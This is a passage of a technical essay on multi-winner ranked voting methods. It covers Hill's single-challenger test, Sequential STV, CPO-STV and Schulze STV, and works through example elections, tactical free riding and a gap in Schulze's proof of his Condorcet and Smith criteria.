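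One could define the right committee as the one that beats every challenger, taken one at a time, and elect it. Hill (1988), in *Some Aspects of Elections*, preferred Condorcet's comparisons for one seat and STV for several, and tentatively suggested a way to combine them. Hill (1995), in *Trying to find a winning set of candidates*, still found the single-challenger idea "very attractive", but gave two elections that count against it.

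In one of them, no pair beats every challenger. Four voters fill two seats with the ballots AB, BC, CD and DA, so the quota is 1⅓. When D challenges {A, B}, C is not standing and the CD ballot counts for D, who has two votes. D's surplus raises A to the quota, and B loses with one vote. In the same way, {A, D} loses a seat to C, {C, D} to B, and {B, C} to A, which brings back {A, B}. The other two pairs, {A, C} and {B, D}, lose a seat to either challenger. This result is unsurprising, because it is the several-seat version of a majority cycle. Hill's other election is a more serious problem for extending the criterion, because two different pairs each beat every challenger.

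### Both pairs pass

There are 54 voters, two seats and four candidates, and every ballot lists one or two names.

| First choice | Voters who list nobody else | Voters with a second choice | First preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 4 for C, 4 for D | 14 |
| B | 6 | 4 for C, 4 for D | 14 |
| C | 5 | 4 for A, 4 for B | 13 |
| D | 5 | 4 for A, 4 for B | 13 |

With four candidates there are four possible three-way contests. In each, the absent candidate's ballots go to their second choices or run out.

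| Standing | Votes | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | A 18, B 18, C 13 | A and B |
| A, B, D | A 18, B 18, D 13 | A and B |
| A, C, D | A 14, C 17, D 17 | C and D |
| B, C, D | B 14, C 17, D 17 | C and D |

The quota is 18 and nobody has more than that, so the candidate with the fewest votes drops out. {A, B} keeps both seats against C and against D, and {C, D} keeps both seats against A and against B. Meek's version of STV elects the same pairs.

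Both pairs beat every challenger because votes transferred from the candidate left out of each contest go to the pair, not the challenger. D's supporters who name a second choice all name A or B. If C challenges {A, B}, D's absence therefore gives A and B four extra votes each and C none. Likewise, if A challenges {C, D}, B's absence gives C and D four extra votes each and A none.

This cannot happen with one seat, because any two committees that both pass must differ by at least two members. Two committees of k members that differ by only one have k+1 candidates between them, and the contest among those candidates has only one result, so they cannot both pass.

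So finding one committee that passes does not end the search. Hill shows that it is not enough to look for a rival only among the committees that share no member with it. With 20 more voters who list only E, 20 more who list only F, and four seats to fill, {A, B, E, F} and {C, D, E, F} both pass, although they share E and F.

Counting victories does not decide between the two pairs either. Gazeley (2000), in *STV with Elimination by Electability Scores*, describes holding every possible (k+1)-way contest and electing the committee that wins the most. In Hill's election, {A, B} and {C, D} win two contests each, and Gazeley acknowledges that such ties can occur. He also points out that 15 candidates for five seats would need 5,005 contests, and that the 27 candidates who once stood for 15 seats on the Electoral Reform Society's council would have needed 13,037,895.

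### A margin of two votes

CPO-STV can choose between the two pairs because it compares them directly. Each candidate is in exactly one of the pairs, so no votes transfer. {A, B} beats {C, D} because 28 voters rank A or B first and only 26 rank C or D first. {A, B} also beats the four mixed pairs, so it wins the election.

Hill says that anyone looking at the votes can see that {A, B} is the better choice, but doesn't explain why. Ordinary STV also elects A and B, whichever of C and D drops out first. A and B are also Gehrlein's committee, since each beats both C and D head to head by 18 to 17.

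These results are not independent evidence, though. Apart from the 22 ballots that list a single name, the ballots are symmetric, since exchanging A with C and B with D on all 32 of them gives the same set of ballots. Any rule that treats candidates alike must therefore tie {A, B} with {C, D} on those 32. The only argument for {A, B} over {C, D} is that 12 voters list only A or only B, while 10 list only C or only D.

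That is a good enough reason to prefer {A, B}. Those 22 ballots are the only evidence that distinguishes the pairs, and nobody would object if a candidate won a one-seat election with 28 votes out of 54. But the reason is fragile. If any three of the 12 stay at home, {C, D} wins the direct comparison by 26 to 25, and ordinary STV also elects C and D. Both seats change hands, although both pairs pass the single-challenger test before and after. *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* (2024) shows that many rules are this sensitive. Removing some single-name ballots can replace every winner under Scottish STV, Meek's method and the expanding approvals rule.

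### Sequential STV

Hill had already built a counting method on single challenges, and he and Simon Gazeley later revised it twice. They wanted to fix a fault in STV's elimination rule that Hill, in 1994, called premature exclusion. Hill thought something had gone wrong if A lost because B stood and B then lost as well, whereas if B won, it was just bad luck for A.

The version that Hill and Gazeley published in 2002 works as follows.

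1. Hold an ordinary STV count. Call its winners "probables" and put the losers in a queue, with those who lasted longest at the front. The runner-up goes to the back, having already failed against these probables.
2. The candidate at the head of the queue challenges the probables in a (k+1)-way contest.
3. A challenger who fails goes to the back of the queue. A challenger who succeeds becomes a probable at once, and the candidate who lost goes to the back.
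4. When everyone in the queue has failed against the same probables, those probables win the election.

Elimination of the lowest candidate in a crowded field happens only in the initial count, which merely supplies a starting point. Here is their example with two seats and 422 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 104 | A E B C D |
| 103 | B E C D A |
| 102 | C E D B A |
| 101 | D E B C A |
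| 12 | E first, then each of the others second on three ballots |

STV eliminates E first, with 12 votes, and elects B and C. It would elect the same two even if the other 410 voters had ranked E last. Sequential STV starts with B and C. D challenges and fails, and then E challenges. With A and D out of this contest, their 205 ballots go to E, who has 217 votes against a quota of 140⅔. Nearly all of E's surplus goes to B, so E replaces C. A and D then challenge B and E and fail, so B and E win.

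In Hill's 54-voter election, the initial count produces A and B, who survive both challenges. C and D would also have survived if they had been the starting pair. Hill and Gazeley tried choosing the initial probables at random, and nearly always reached the same answer as an STV count. In Hill's election, however, a random start leads to {A, B} or {C, D} with equal chances, so they advise against choosing at random.

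The queue was the main improvement on the 1994 method, which tested all the challengers against one set of probables before making any change. With one seat, that method could fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In one of Hill's examples, D has no first preferences but beats each of three rivals, yet the 1994 method elects A. The queue always brings a Condorcet winner to the front eventually, and a Condorcet winner who becomes the probable never loses a challenge.

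### When the challenges go in circles

If a set of probables recurs with the queue in the same order as before, the procedure has certainly entered a loop. If the order is different, the count continues until the set recurs once more. In either case, Sequential STV then removes every candidate who has not been a probable since the last restart, and starts again from the current probables.

If there is nobody to remove in this way, a special procedure applies. In 2002 the procedure was to hold every (k+1)-way contest that included all the candidates who had been probables throughout, and to give seats one by one to the candidates with the best results. Hill and Gazeley replaced it in 2005 after finding two elections that it handled badly.

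One election had 80 voters, nine candidates and three seats. A coalition of 41 voters ranked A, B, C and D above everyone else, and the quota was 20, so Droop proportionality guaranteed them two seats. The 2002 version elected D, E and F, which gave them only one. The other election, with 40 candidates for nine seats, would have taken an estimated total of more than 177,000 STV counts.

The new procedure removes one candidate at a time. It gives each remaining candidate a Borda score, and candidates left off a ballot share their points equally. It then removes the candidate with the lowest score among those who have not been probables throughout, and the challenges resume. This elects A, D and E in the 80-voter election and needs 835 counts in the larger one. Hill and Gazeley consider Borda scores a very poor way to elect anybody, but good enough for choosing whom to drop from a cycle.

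They also prove that the 2005 version satisfies Droop proportionality. Suppose a solid coalition is entitled to x seats. The initial STV count makes at least x of its candidates probables. Each later change comes from another STV count, so at least x of the coalition's candidates are still probables. After a loop, removing the candidates who have never been probables leaves at least x from the coalition. If exactly x are left, all of them have been probables throughout, so the Borda step cannot exclude them. If more than x are left, the Borda step removes only one candidate, so at least x remain.

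The method can still miss a committee that passes the test, even if it is the only one that does. Douglas Woodall devised an example with two seats and 80 ballots: 11 AC, 9 ADEF, 10 BC, 9 BDEF, 10 CA, 10 CB, 10 EFDA and 11 FDEB. {A, B} is the only pair that beats every challenger. But A and B each win a seat only when the other is also standing, so neither can enter as a lone challenger. The initial count elects C and F. D, E and F then replace one another in a cycle beside C, and the loop rule removes A and B because neither has been a probable. Sequential STV elects C and D.

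Hill and Gazeley were not troubled, since they thought it hard to deny that C deserved a seat more than A or B. The direct comparison used in CPO-STV supports them, though only just: {C, D} beats {A, B} by 41 votes to 39. {C, E} and {C, F} beat it by the same score. So even when exactly one committee passes the single-challenger test, it may lose to committees that differ from it by two members. (Tideman's own rule for cycles would nevertheless elect {A, B}, because a loss by two votes is the smallest worst loss of any pair. Confining the choice to the Smith set of committees would not change this. {A, B} belongs to that set, since it beats {A, F}, which beats {C, D} by 41 to 39.)

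### Whether to use it

In 1994 Hill thought the method about as good a cure for premature exclusion as anyone could devise, but he did not recommend it because a later preference could hurt an earlier one. His example has one seat and 58 voters: 25 list only A, 17 rank B first and C second, and 16 list only C. The 1994 method elects A. If A's supporters add C as their second choice, C wins instead, which Hill called "too high a price to pay". The next year he added the 54-voter election and concluded that no algorithm could be best in every case, and that Meek's STV should remain the method for everyday use.

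By 2002 Hill and Gazeley thought Sequential STV "worthy of serious consideration". They argued that voters would have no reason to hold back later preferences if these were as likely to help their favourites as to harm them, and if nobody could predict which. They saw no reason to doubt that both conditions held, but gave no data. This is a weaker assurance than STV's, under which a later preference can never harm an earlier one.

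The method is fast enough to be practical. On an 11-year-old computer, it took 18½ minutes to count an election with 30 candidates for 15 seats, compared with about one minute for ordinary STV. Running every (k+1)-way contest would have required more than 145 million counts.

Its benefit in real elections depends on how often losing candidates change the result. Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, removed one loser at a time from the ballots of 999 Scottish council elections. The winners changed in 49 elections under the Scottish rules and in 24 under Meek's method. In 92 per cent of the Meek cases, the removed candidate's supporters preferred the candidate who won after the removal, which fits Hill's description of premature exclusion.

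In Edinburgh's fifth ward in 2022, Bandel, a Green, won the last seat but would have lost it if any one of the six losing candidates had been removed. One of those six had 17 first preferences, and the quota was 2,684.

Under sequential STV, a loser's withdrawal should rarely change the result. A committee that passes the single-challenger test still passes after a loser withdraws, because its contests against the remaining challengers stay the same. The exceptions would be loops and elections like Hill's, where a withdrawal might change the starting point and lead to a different committee that also passes. But Meek's method alone seems to give most of the benefit, since it halves the number of affected elections and prevents later preferences from harming earlier ones.

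*Voting matters*, the journal that carried all three versions, published no paper on Sequential STV after 2005. Hill later wrote there in favour of Meek's method for Scotland, and Gazeley proposed a different way of eliminating candidates.

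## Schulze STV: comparing committees that differ by one member

Hill's election shows that (k+1)-way contests can support two different committees at once. Schulze STV uses the same contests but also considers how decisively each is won. It replaces vote transfers with a score that measures how well a committee does against one outsider. Schulze (2011), in *Free Riding and Vote Management under Proportional Representation*, offers the method as a remedy for a weakness of STV that lets voters gain by not voting for a favourite who is sure to win.

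### Votes for candidates who do not need them

Suppose A is certain of a seat and B is not. If a voter ranks A first and B second, A's election uses up part of the vote, and only the rest reaches B. If the voter leaves A off the ballot, B gets the whole vote. Schulze calls this Hylland free riding, after Aanund Hylland, who described it in 1992. It works under every version of STV, although A may lose the seat if too many supporters try it.

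Woodall free riding, which Woodall described in 1983, means ranking a hopeless candidate first, ahead of A and B. By the time that candidate is eliminated, A already has a seat, so traditional rules skip A and pass the vote to B at full value. Meek's and Warren's methods prevent this by restarting the count after each elimination.

Schulze looked for Woodall free riders in eight elections held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 1999 and 2005. Voters there can write in any name, so they always have a hopeless candidate to rank first. Of about 140,000 ballots, only 130 ranked a write-in candidate first and listed enough further choices to fit the strategy. Voters may be deterred because the strategy can backfire. Tideman describes a candidate for the Electoral Reform Society's board who asked for first preferences from anyone who didn't want to waste a vote on a sure winner, and who nearly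 won a seat.

Nobody can count Hylland free riders this way, since a ballot without A looks the same whether or not the voter likes A, so the evidence is indirect. A candidate with more than n/(k+2) first preferences always survives until only k+1 candidates are left, and one with more than n/(k+1) needs no further help. A tactical voter should therefore choose a candidate whose total is between those two figures. In Canadian cities that held STV elections every year, almost all first preferences went to k+1 candidates of nearly equal strength. This fits free riding but doesn't prove it, and Schulze concedes that no study had shown that free riding is why popular candidates get fewer first preferences than expected.

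When a party organises the same tactic, it is usually called vote management, and there is plenty of evidence of it. In 1987 the Irish party Fine Gael won one of the four seats in Dublin South-East with 32.0 per cent of first preferences, including 21.1 per cent for Garret FitzGerald and 8.7 per cent for Joseph Doyle. In 1989 FitzGerald advised many supporters to vote for Doyle instead. Doyle rose to 15.9 per cent, FitzGerald fell to 11.7 per cent, and the party won two seats with only 27.7 per cent.

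### Scoring a committee against an outsider

For a committee S and a candidate b outside it, Schulze defines N[S;b] as the largest number x such that every member of S can be given x votes of their own, all from voters who prefer that member to b. Each voter has one vote, which can be split among members. With one seat, N[{a};b] is the number of voters who prefer a to b.

Here are 90 ballots for two seats:

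| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | Andrea, Brad, Carter |
| 38 | Andrea, Carter, Brad |
| 13 | Carter, Andrea, Brad |
| 27 | Brad first |

The score for {Andrea, Brad} against Carter excludes the 13 voters who rank Carter first. Of the rest, 38 prefer only Andrea to Carter, 27 prefer only Brad, and 12 prefer both. Giving Andrea half a vote from those 12 and Brad the other 11.5 leaves each with 38.5 votes, so N[{Andrea, Brad};Carter] = 38.5.

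The score of {Andrea, Carter} against Brad leaves out Brad's 27 voters. The remaining 63 all prefer Andrea to Brad, and 51 of them also prefer Carter to Brad, so they can be split equally between Andrea and Carter, 31.5 each. {Andrea, Brad} therefore beats {Andrea, Carter} by 38.5 to 31.5. {Brad, Carter} scores at most 20 against Andrea, because only 40 voters rank anybody above her. Andrea and Brad win, as they do under STV.

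When ballots are complete, there is a formula for the score. For any non-empty subset T of S, let v(T) be the number of voters who prefer at least one member of T to b, and let |T| be the number of members in T. Then

N[S;b] = the smallest value of v(T)/|T| over all non-empty subsets T of S.

The score can't be higher than this. If each member of T has x votes, those |T|·x votes all come from the v(T) voters who prefer some member of T to b. So x is at most v(T)/|T| for every T.

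To show that the score reaches the minimum of these fractions, let the target x be no larger than any of them. Among the ways of distributing votes that give no member more than x, let us take one with the largest total. Suppose some member a has less than x. Let T consist of a and every member who could pass votes to a, directly or through other members, without any vote going to someone its voter ranks below b.

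If a voter prefers some member of T to b, the members of T must already hold all of that voter's vote. If part of it were unused, that part could go to T and on to a, and the total would rise. If a member outside T held part of it, that member could pass it into T and so would belong to T. The members of T therefore hold exactly v(T) votes. None of them has more than x, and a has less than x, so v(T) is smaller than |T|·x. This contradicts the choice of x, so every member must reach the target.

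With two seats, the score is the smallest of three terms: each member's head-to-head count against b, and half the number of voters who prefer either member to b. For {Andrea, Carter} against Brad, these are 63, 51 and 63/2, so the score is 31.5. On the 49–49–2 ballots, {A, B} scores 49 against the Condorcet winner C, while {A, C} scores 25.5 against B and {B, C} scores 25.5 against A, so C loses here too.

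### How much strategy the score resists

The design of Schulze STV makes some tactics useless. If we compare {A, B, C} with {A, B, D}, the scores depend only on which candidates each voter ranks above C and above D, so the order in which a voter ranks A and B makes no difference. Schulze requires this because, he argues, once voters understand free riding, the order in which they rank safe candidates reflects only their tactical skill and their information about other voters. Putting a hopeless candidate first doesn't help either, because it doesn't affect comparisons between committees that don't include that candidate.

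However, ranking the candidate in danger above the safe favourite still has an effect. Suppose some of the 38 voters in the 90-voter election rank Carter first, Andrea second and Brad third. Andrea keeps her seat however many of them do this, so only the other seat is in doubt.

| Voters who switch | Carter's first preferences | Winner with Andrea under STV | Scores of {Andrea, Brad} and {Andrea, Carter} | Winner with Andrea under Schulze STV |
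| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13 | Brad | 38.5 and 31.5 | Brad |
| 11 | 24 | Carter | 33 and 31.5 | Brad |
| 15 | 28 | Carter | 31 and 31.5 | Carter |
| 18 | 31 | Carter | 29.5 and 31.5 | Carter |

The tactic takes 11 voters under STV and 15 under Schulze STV. If 18 voters use it, Andrea and Carter each have more than the quota of 30, so every method that satisfies Droop proportionality must elect both.

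Schulze claims that the method is vulnerable to free riding and vote management only where it would otherwise have to violate Droop proportionality. In the row with 15 switchers, for example, Carter has only 28 first preferences, so the ballots as cast do not entitle him to a seat. But his supporters could have forced the result under any proportional method by persuading three more people to switch. The original score of 31.5 already indicated this, because a score above the quota means that the committee's supporters can divide their first preferences so that every member gets more than a quota.

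The claim has a short argument when only k+1 candidates stand and all ballots are complete. The committee elected by an STV count always scores at least a quota against the excluded candidate, because each winner ends with at least a quota of votes, all from voters who prefer that winner to the excluded candidate. A committee that scores less than a quota therefore can't win. Voters who already rank all its members above the excluded candidate can't raise its score by rearranging their ballots, because their votes already count for every member.

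Despite this argument, a voter who ranks one of the members below the outsider could still raise the score by ranking the outsider last. More importantly, the argument applies equally to ordinary STV, since the committee it elects from k+1 candidates also always scores at least a quota. Any advantage of Schulze STV must therefore come from larger fields, where voters have more chances to exploit the order of elimination. It is only a hope that real voters would then give up free riding, and no election has tested it.

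### Ballots that leave candidates out

The score depends on whether each voter prefers a member to the outsider, but many voters express no preference between them. The usual remedy, symmetric completion, divides such a ballot equally among all possible orders, so even a blank ballot can change the result. Schulze instead uses proportional completion, which divides the ballot in the same proportions as the voters who did express a preference. If 56 voters prefer A to B and 44 prefer B to A, a voter who ranks neither counts as 0.56 of a vote for A over B and 0.44 for B over A.

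The program treats ties between several candidates the same way. If a voter doesn't distinguish between three candidates, it copies the orders of all the voters who do, giving each an equal share of the vote, and repeats the step for any ties that remain. If nobody distinguishes between them, all orders get equal shares. In Hill's example of 180 voters who list only E, proportional completion gives them the same mix of opinions about the other candidates as the 60 earlier voters, so they would no longer push the contest between B and C towards a tie.

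The program completes the ballots separately for each outsider. It uses only whether each voter ranks each member above the outsider, below the outsider or neither, so with four seats there are 3⁴ = 81 possible patterns, however many people vote.

### Strongest paths

The scores compare two committees only if they differ by one member. But we can get from any committee to any other by replacing one member at a time, so a chain of these comparisons connects every pair. Here are 166 ballots for two seats:

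| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 66 | D |
| 40 | A |
| 25 | B A C |
| 30 | C B A |
| 5 | C A B |

The quota is 55⅓, so D is sure of a seat, and every committee without D loses to every committee with D that shares one of its members. The choice is between three committees, and they form a cycle:

| Comparison | Scores | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {A, D} beats {C, D} | 65.5 to 50.5 | 15 |
| {C, D} beats {B, D} | 66.5 to 59.9 | 6.6 |
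| {B, D} beats {A, D} | 60.5 to 55.5 | 5 |

Schulze STV resolves the cycle by comparing paths. A path is a series of committees, each differing from the next by one member, and its strength is that of its weakest link. The path from {A, D} through {C, D} to {B, D} has a strength of 6.6, while the strongest path back is the direct one, with a strength of 5. So {A, D} ranks above {B, D}, despite losing to it directly. {A, D} also ranks above {C, D}, because the direct link from {A, D} to {C, D} has a strength of 15 and the path back through {B, D} has a strength of only 5, so A and D win.

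In general, committee X ranks above committee Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X. Schulze proves that this relation is transitive, so the ranking has no cycles and at least one committee has no other above it. The proof allows several ways of measuring a link, and this section uses margins, as Schulze does in his worked example. If several committees have none above them, a one-seat ranking of all the candidates breaks the tie. Between two tied committees, the preferred one contains the highest-ranked candidate who belongs to only one of them.

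Paths also settle Hill's 54-voter election. After proportional completion, {A, B} beats each mixed pair (one of A or B with one of C or D) by 19.84 to 17.08, and {C, D} beats each mixed pair by 19.13 to 17.44. Any path between {A, B} and {C, D} must pass through a mixed pair, so it includes a loss. The smallest possible loss is 1.69 from {A, B} to {C, D} and 2.76 in the other direction, so {A, B} wins, as it does under ordinary STV and CPO-STV.

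### A second choice that costs the first choice a seat

Under STV, a voter's later choices cannot hurt their earlier ones. Schulze STV lacks this property, which is called later-no-harm. Suppose the 40 voters who listed only A now add B as their second choice. {B, D} still beats {A, D} by 60.5 to 55.5, but it now also beats {C, D}, by 65.5 to 50.5. This removes the cycle and B takes A's seat, so those 40 voters would have done better to list only A.

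Under ordinary STV, A wins a seat either way. B has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated, and B's 25 votes raise A from 40 to 65. The count never uses the second choices of A's supporters.

As with CPO-STV, the one-seat case makes some loss of this kind unavoidable. The loss still weakens the case for the method as a cure for tactical voting, because a voter has less reason to leave off a safe favourite but may now have a reason to leave off everyone else. However, the 40 voters would have had to foresee the cycle to exploit this, whereas leaving off a safe favourite requires only a rough idea of who is popular.

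### Computing and use

With 15 candidates for seven seats, 180,180 pairs of committees differ by one member, while CPO-STV compares 20.7 million pairs. With 20 candidates for ten seats, the figures are 9.2 million and 17 billion.

Finding the strongest paths takes more work, because the number of steps in the standard algorithm is the cube of the number of committees. That is about 270 billion in the smaller election, which a computer can manage, and about six quadrillion in the larger. Each score also has to be calculated, and the formula involves 15 subsets for a committee of four and 1,023 for a committee of ten. Instead of using this formula, Schulze treats the votes as a flow through a network and lowers the target until every member can reach it, which takes 13 rounds for one score in his 460-voter example.

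Most elections probably don't require comparing all the committees. Schulze STV always elects a candidate who wins every (k+1)-way contest, so a program can discard the committees that leave such a candidate out. In the 460-voter election, the method elects the same four candidates as Meek's version of STV.

Working software for Schulze STV has existed since at least December 2009, when Schulze (2009) sent a program to a mailing list of Software in the Public Interest, a non-profit organisation that supports free software projects. He also sent a trial recount of the organisation's 2007 election using the new method. There is no clear evidence that any organisation has adopted Schulze STV for its own elections.

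## Schulze's Condorcet and Smith criteria for several seats

Schulze STV decides every (k+1)-way contest by comparing scores. Schulze also uses these contests to define a general criterion, starting from the reason the Condorcet criterion matters for one seat. A candidate who beats every rival still beats the rest if some rivals withdraw, so electing that candidate ensures that no loser has changed the result by standing.

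### Winning every (k+1)-way contest

Schulze wants a version for k seats to have three properties:

- No election has more than k Condorcet winners, because all of them must get seats.
- A Condorcet winner remains one when other candidates withdraw.
- The definition is as easy to meet as possible, so that the criterion settles as many seats as it can.

Schulze defines a Condorcet winner as a candidate who wins a seat in every (k+1)-way contest that includes them. The Condorcet criterion requires a method to elect all such candidates when all the candidates stand.

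There cannot be k+1 Condorcet winners, because they could all meet in one contest, and one of them would lose it. A Condorcet winner remains one when another candidate withdraws, because a withdrawal only removes contests. The third property explains why each contest has k+1 candidates. With fewer, nobody can lose, and requiring victories in larger contests as well would disqualify some candidates. With one seat, the contests are head-to-head comparisons, and the definition gives the usual Condorcet winner if the method follows the majority when only two candidates stand.

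This removes the conflict with Droop proportionality. A and B win the only three-way contest in the 49–49–2 election, even though C beats each of them head to head, so A and B are the Condorcet winners. A candidate with more than a quota of first preferences keeps them no matter who else withdraws, and so wins every contest under any method that satisfies Droop proportionality.

Schulze likewise defines a Condorcet loser as a candidate who loses every (k+1)-way contest. There can be at most one, because two Condorcet losers would meet in some contest, and each contest has only one loser. A weak Condorcet winner wins or ties every contest, and the criterion requires that this candidate win or tie for a seat.

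### An election with 252 contests

In Schulze's 460-voter election from Tideman's collection, labelled A53, ten candidates, a to j, compete for four seats. Each takes part in 126 of the 252 five-way contests. Under Schulze STV, the results are:

| Candidate | Won | Tied | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, g and j (each) | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 125 | 1 | 0 |
| f | 125 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 121 | 1 | 4 |
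| e | 111 | 0 | 15 |
| h | 59 | 0 | 67 |
| c | 45 | 2 | 79 |
| i | 41 | 2 | 83 |

The criterion gives seats to a, g and j, while Droop proportionality guarantees a seat only to j. The fourth seat goes to d, who is a weak Condorcet winner. The closest challenger is f, whose only defeat is against a, d, g and j. In that contest, {a, d, g, j} scores 101.35 against f, and {a, f, g, j} scores 101.10 against d, so d wins the seat by a quarter of a vote.

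Schulze ran the same analysis on 66 elections from the collection. Of these, 45 had k Condorcet winners, enough to fill every seat, 16 had k − 1, and five had fewer. Droop proportionality narrowed the choice to one committee in only three of the 66. These figures make the Condorcet criterion look slightly more decisive than it is, because 13 of the 45 elections had only k + 1 candidates and so consisted of a single contest, which produces k Condorcet winners unless there is a tie. Of the 53 remaining elections, 32 had k Condorcet winners.

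### Dependence on the method

The main objection, which Schulze himself raises, is that the method under test also decides the contests. Plurality-at-large, in which voters give one vote to each of k candidates, produces different Condorcet winners from STV. Schulze concludes that the criterion concerns a method's inner logic. A method fails only if its results in small contests conflict with its result in the full election.

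A method can therefore pass and still be unfair. Suppose voters give each candidate up to ten points and the k candidates with the highest totals win. There are three seats, 51 voters give ten points each to A, B and C, and 49 give ten points each to D, E and F. A, B and C win with 510 points each against 490 for each of the others, so 49 per cent of the voters elect nobody they supported. Withdrawals do not change anybody's total, so A, B and C also win every four-way contest. The method always passes, because any candidate outside the top k would lose or tie a contest against those k, who have at least as many points.

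Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* raises this objection about two such methods, Bloc Score and Bloc Ranked Pairs. Bloc Ranked Pairs ranks the candidates by a one-seat Condorcet method and elects the top k. The article concludes that Schulze's criterion should be one of several tests, which seems right.

Plurality-at-large itself fails the criterion. Suppose there are two seats, and three blocs of 33 voters have the favourite pairs AB, CD and EF. All of them rank X third and the remaining candidates in alphabetical order. In a three-way contest, each voter votes for two candidates and leaves out one. When X faces a bloc's two favourites, that bloc's 33 voters leave out X, but the other 66 voters all leave out the alphabetically later favourite. In every other contest that includes X, all voters vote for X. X therefore wins a seat in every three-way contest, but gets no votes in the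 full election because all voters vote for their two favourites.

Schulze's 2011 draft has an earlier definition that does not depend on the method. Under that definition, someone is a Condorcet candidate if every committee without them scores less than a quota against them. A committee that scores more than a quota could use vote management to keep the outsider from winning a seat, so a Condorcet candidate is safe from that tactic.

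This definition uses only the ballots and the quota. There are still at most k such candidates, because in any (k+1)-way contest an STV count produces a committee that scores at least a quota against the loser. Candidates a, g and j also pass this test in the 460-voter election, where the quota is 92. The highest score against g is 91.3.

### STV and CPO-STV

Ordinary STV fails Schulze's criterion even with one seat, where it is the alternative vote and can eliminate a Condorcet winner, as it does on Woodall's 100 ballots. It also fails with several seats, as in the following two-seat election, where 100 voters rank their third and fourth choices in alphabetical order.

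| First choice | Voters | Second choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24 | 12 B, 6 C, 6 D |
| B | 22 | 10 A, 6 C, 6 D |
| C | 28 | 14 A, 14 B |
| D | 26 | 13 A, 13 B |

The quota is 33⅓, and the first count decides each of the four possible contests:

| Absent | Votes | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B 34, C 34, D 32 | B and C |
| B | A 34, C 34, D 32 | A and C |
| C | A 38, B 36, D 26 | A and B |
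| D | A 37, B 35, C 28 | A and B |

Every winner here has more than a quota, so all methods that satisfy Droop proportionality give these results. A and B win every contest they enter and also meet the 2011 definition.

When all four candidates stand, nobody has a quota, so STV eliminates B, who has the fewest votes, and elects A and C. If D had not stood, A and B would have won. D wins no seat but causes B to lose one, which the criterion is meant to prevent.

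CPO-STV elects C and D, so neither Condorcet winner gets a seat. {A, B} beats all four mixed pairs by at least nine votes. But {C, D} beats {A, B} by 54 to 46, because these two pairs share no member and so only first preferences count. {C, D} loses only to {A, C} and {B, C}, by 2⅔ votes each, so min-max elects it. Ranked pairs and Schulze's beatpath method would also elect {C, D} from these margins.

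This result is hard to defend. A and B each beat C by 66 to 34 and D by 68 to 32, and either C or D would lose if the other withdrew. The problem comes from comparing committees that differ by two members, which is not part of the criterion. Schulze STV compares only committees that differ by one member, so it never counts the 54 votes against the 46, and it elects A and B. Sequential STV also elects A and B, because B challenges the initial winners and replaces C.

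CPO-STV satisfies the criterion if some committee beats every other. A committee that omits the Condorcet winner loses to the neighbouring committee that wins the contest between the first committee's members and the Condorcet winner. CPO-STV can therefore fail only when there is a cycle among committees.

### The Smith criterion

Often no single candidate has a claim to a seat, but a group of candidates does. Schulze's Smith criterion covers this case. Take a set T of candidates and a number x that is no larger than k or the size of T. Suppose that, for every y from 1 to x, the following holds:

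*In every (k+1)-way contest with exactly y members of T, all y of them win seats.*

Then at least x members of T must win seats in the full election. If T has only one member, this is the Condorcet criterion. With one seat, x and y can only be 1, so the condition is that each member of T beats each outsider, and the criterion becomes the ordinary Smith criterion.

In the 460-voter election, take T = {d, f} and x = 1. Whenever only one of these two candidates stands, that candidate wins, so the criterion gives the last seat to d or f. Since a, g and j take the other seats, only two of the 210 possible committees remain.

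Schulze requires the condition for smaller values of y as well as for y = x. With six seats, for example, it must hold when two members of T stand, not only when six stand. Schulze uses Hill's election to show why. The election has two seats, and {A, B} and {C, D} each beat every challenger, so the condition for y = 2 alone would require electing all four candidates.

The condition for y = 1 removes both demands, because A loses when standing against C and D, and C loses when standing against A and B. The criterion still rules out most committees. Consider the set {A, C} with x = 1. A and C each win against B and D, so at least one of them must get a seat. The same is true of {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. (Schulze's text prints {A, C} twice and omits {B, C}.) Only {A, B} and {C, D} include a member of each of the four sets, so the criterion allows those two pairs and leaves the choice between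 them to the method.

If a method satisfies the Smith criterion, and satisfies Droop proportionality whenever k+1 candidates stand, then it satisfies Droop proportionality in every election. Suppose a solid coalition of more than x quotas supports T. In a contest among k+1 candidates that includes y members of T, where y is at most x, the coalition has more than y quotas, so all y members win. The Smith criterion's condition is therefore met, and at least x members of T must win seats in the full election. Bloc Score's unfairness arises in the small contests, and the criterion only carries it over to the full election.

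### Schulze's proof and a gap in it

Schulze states that his method satisfies the Condorcet criterion, the Smith criterion and Droop proportionality. The three proofs have the same form and assume only that any win counts as stronger than any tie or defeat, so a path made entirely of wins is stronger than one containing a tie or defeat.

Let b be a Condorcet winner and W a committee without b.

1. Hold the contest among b and the members of W. Since b wins a seat, the winning committee W′ includes b, and it beats W directly.
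2. Any path from W back to W′ must at some step bring b in. Schulze argues that this step cannot be a win, because b wins every contest.
3. The path from W′ to W is therefore stronger than any path back, and W cannot win the election.

In the proof of the Smith criterion, a committee with fewer than x members of T loses in this way to a committee with one more member of T, and repeating the argument brings the number up to x. The proof of Droop proportionality compares committees with j and j + 1 of a coalition's candidates.

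The second step does not always hold. If b wins a contest, then some committee with b beats the committee without b. Another committee with b may still lose to it. Here is an election for two seats with 300 voters, where this changes the result:

| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 66 each | A B C D, B C A D and C A B D |
| 34 each | D A B C, D B C A and D C A B |

D has 102 first preferences and the quota is 100, so Droop proportionality guarantees D a seat. In the contest among A, B and D, the scores are:

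| Committee | Against | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {A, D} | B | 102 |
| {A, B} | D | 99 |
| {B, D} | A | 84 |

{A, D} wins the contest, so D gets a seat. The ballots are symmetric under rotation of A, B and C, so D also wins the other two contests. But {A, B} beats {B, D} by 15 votes.

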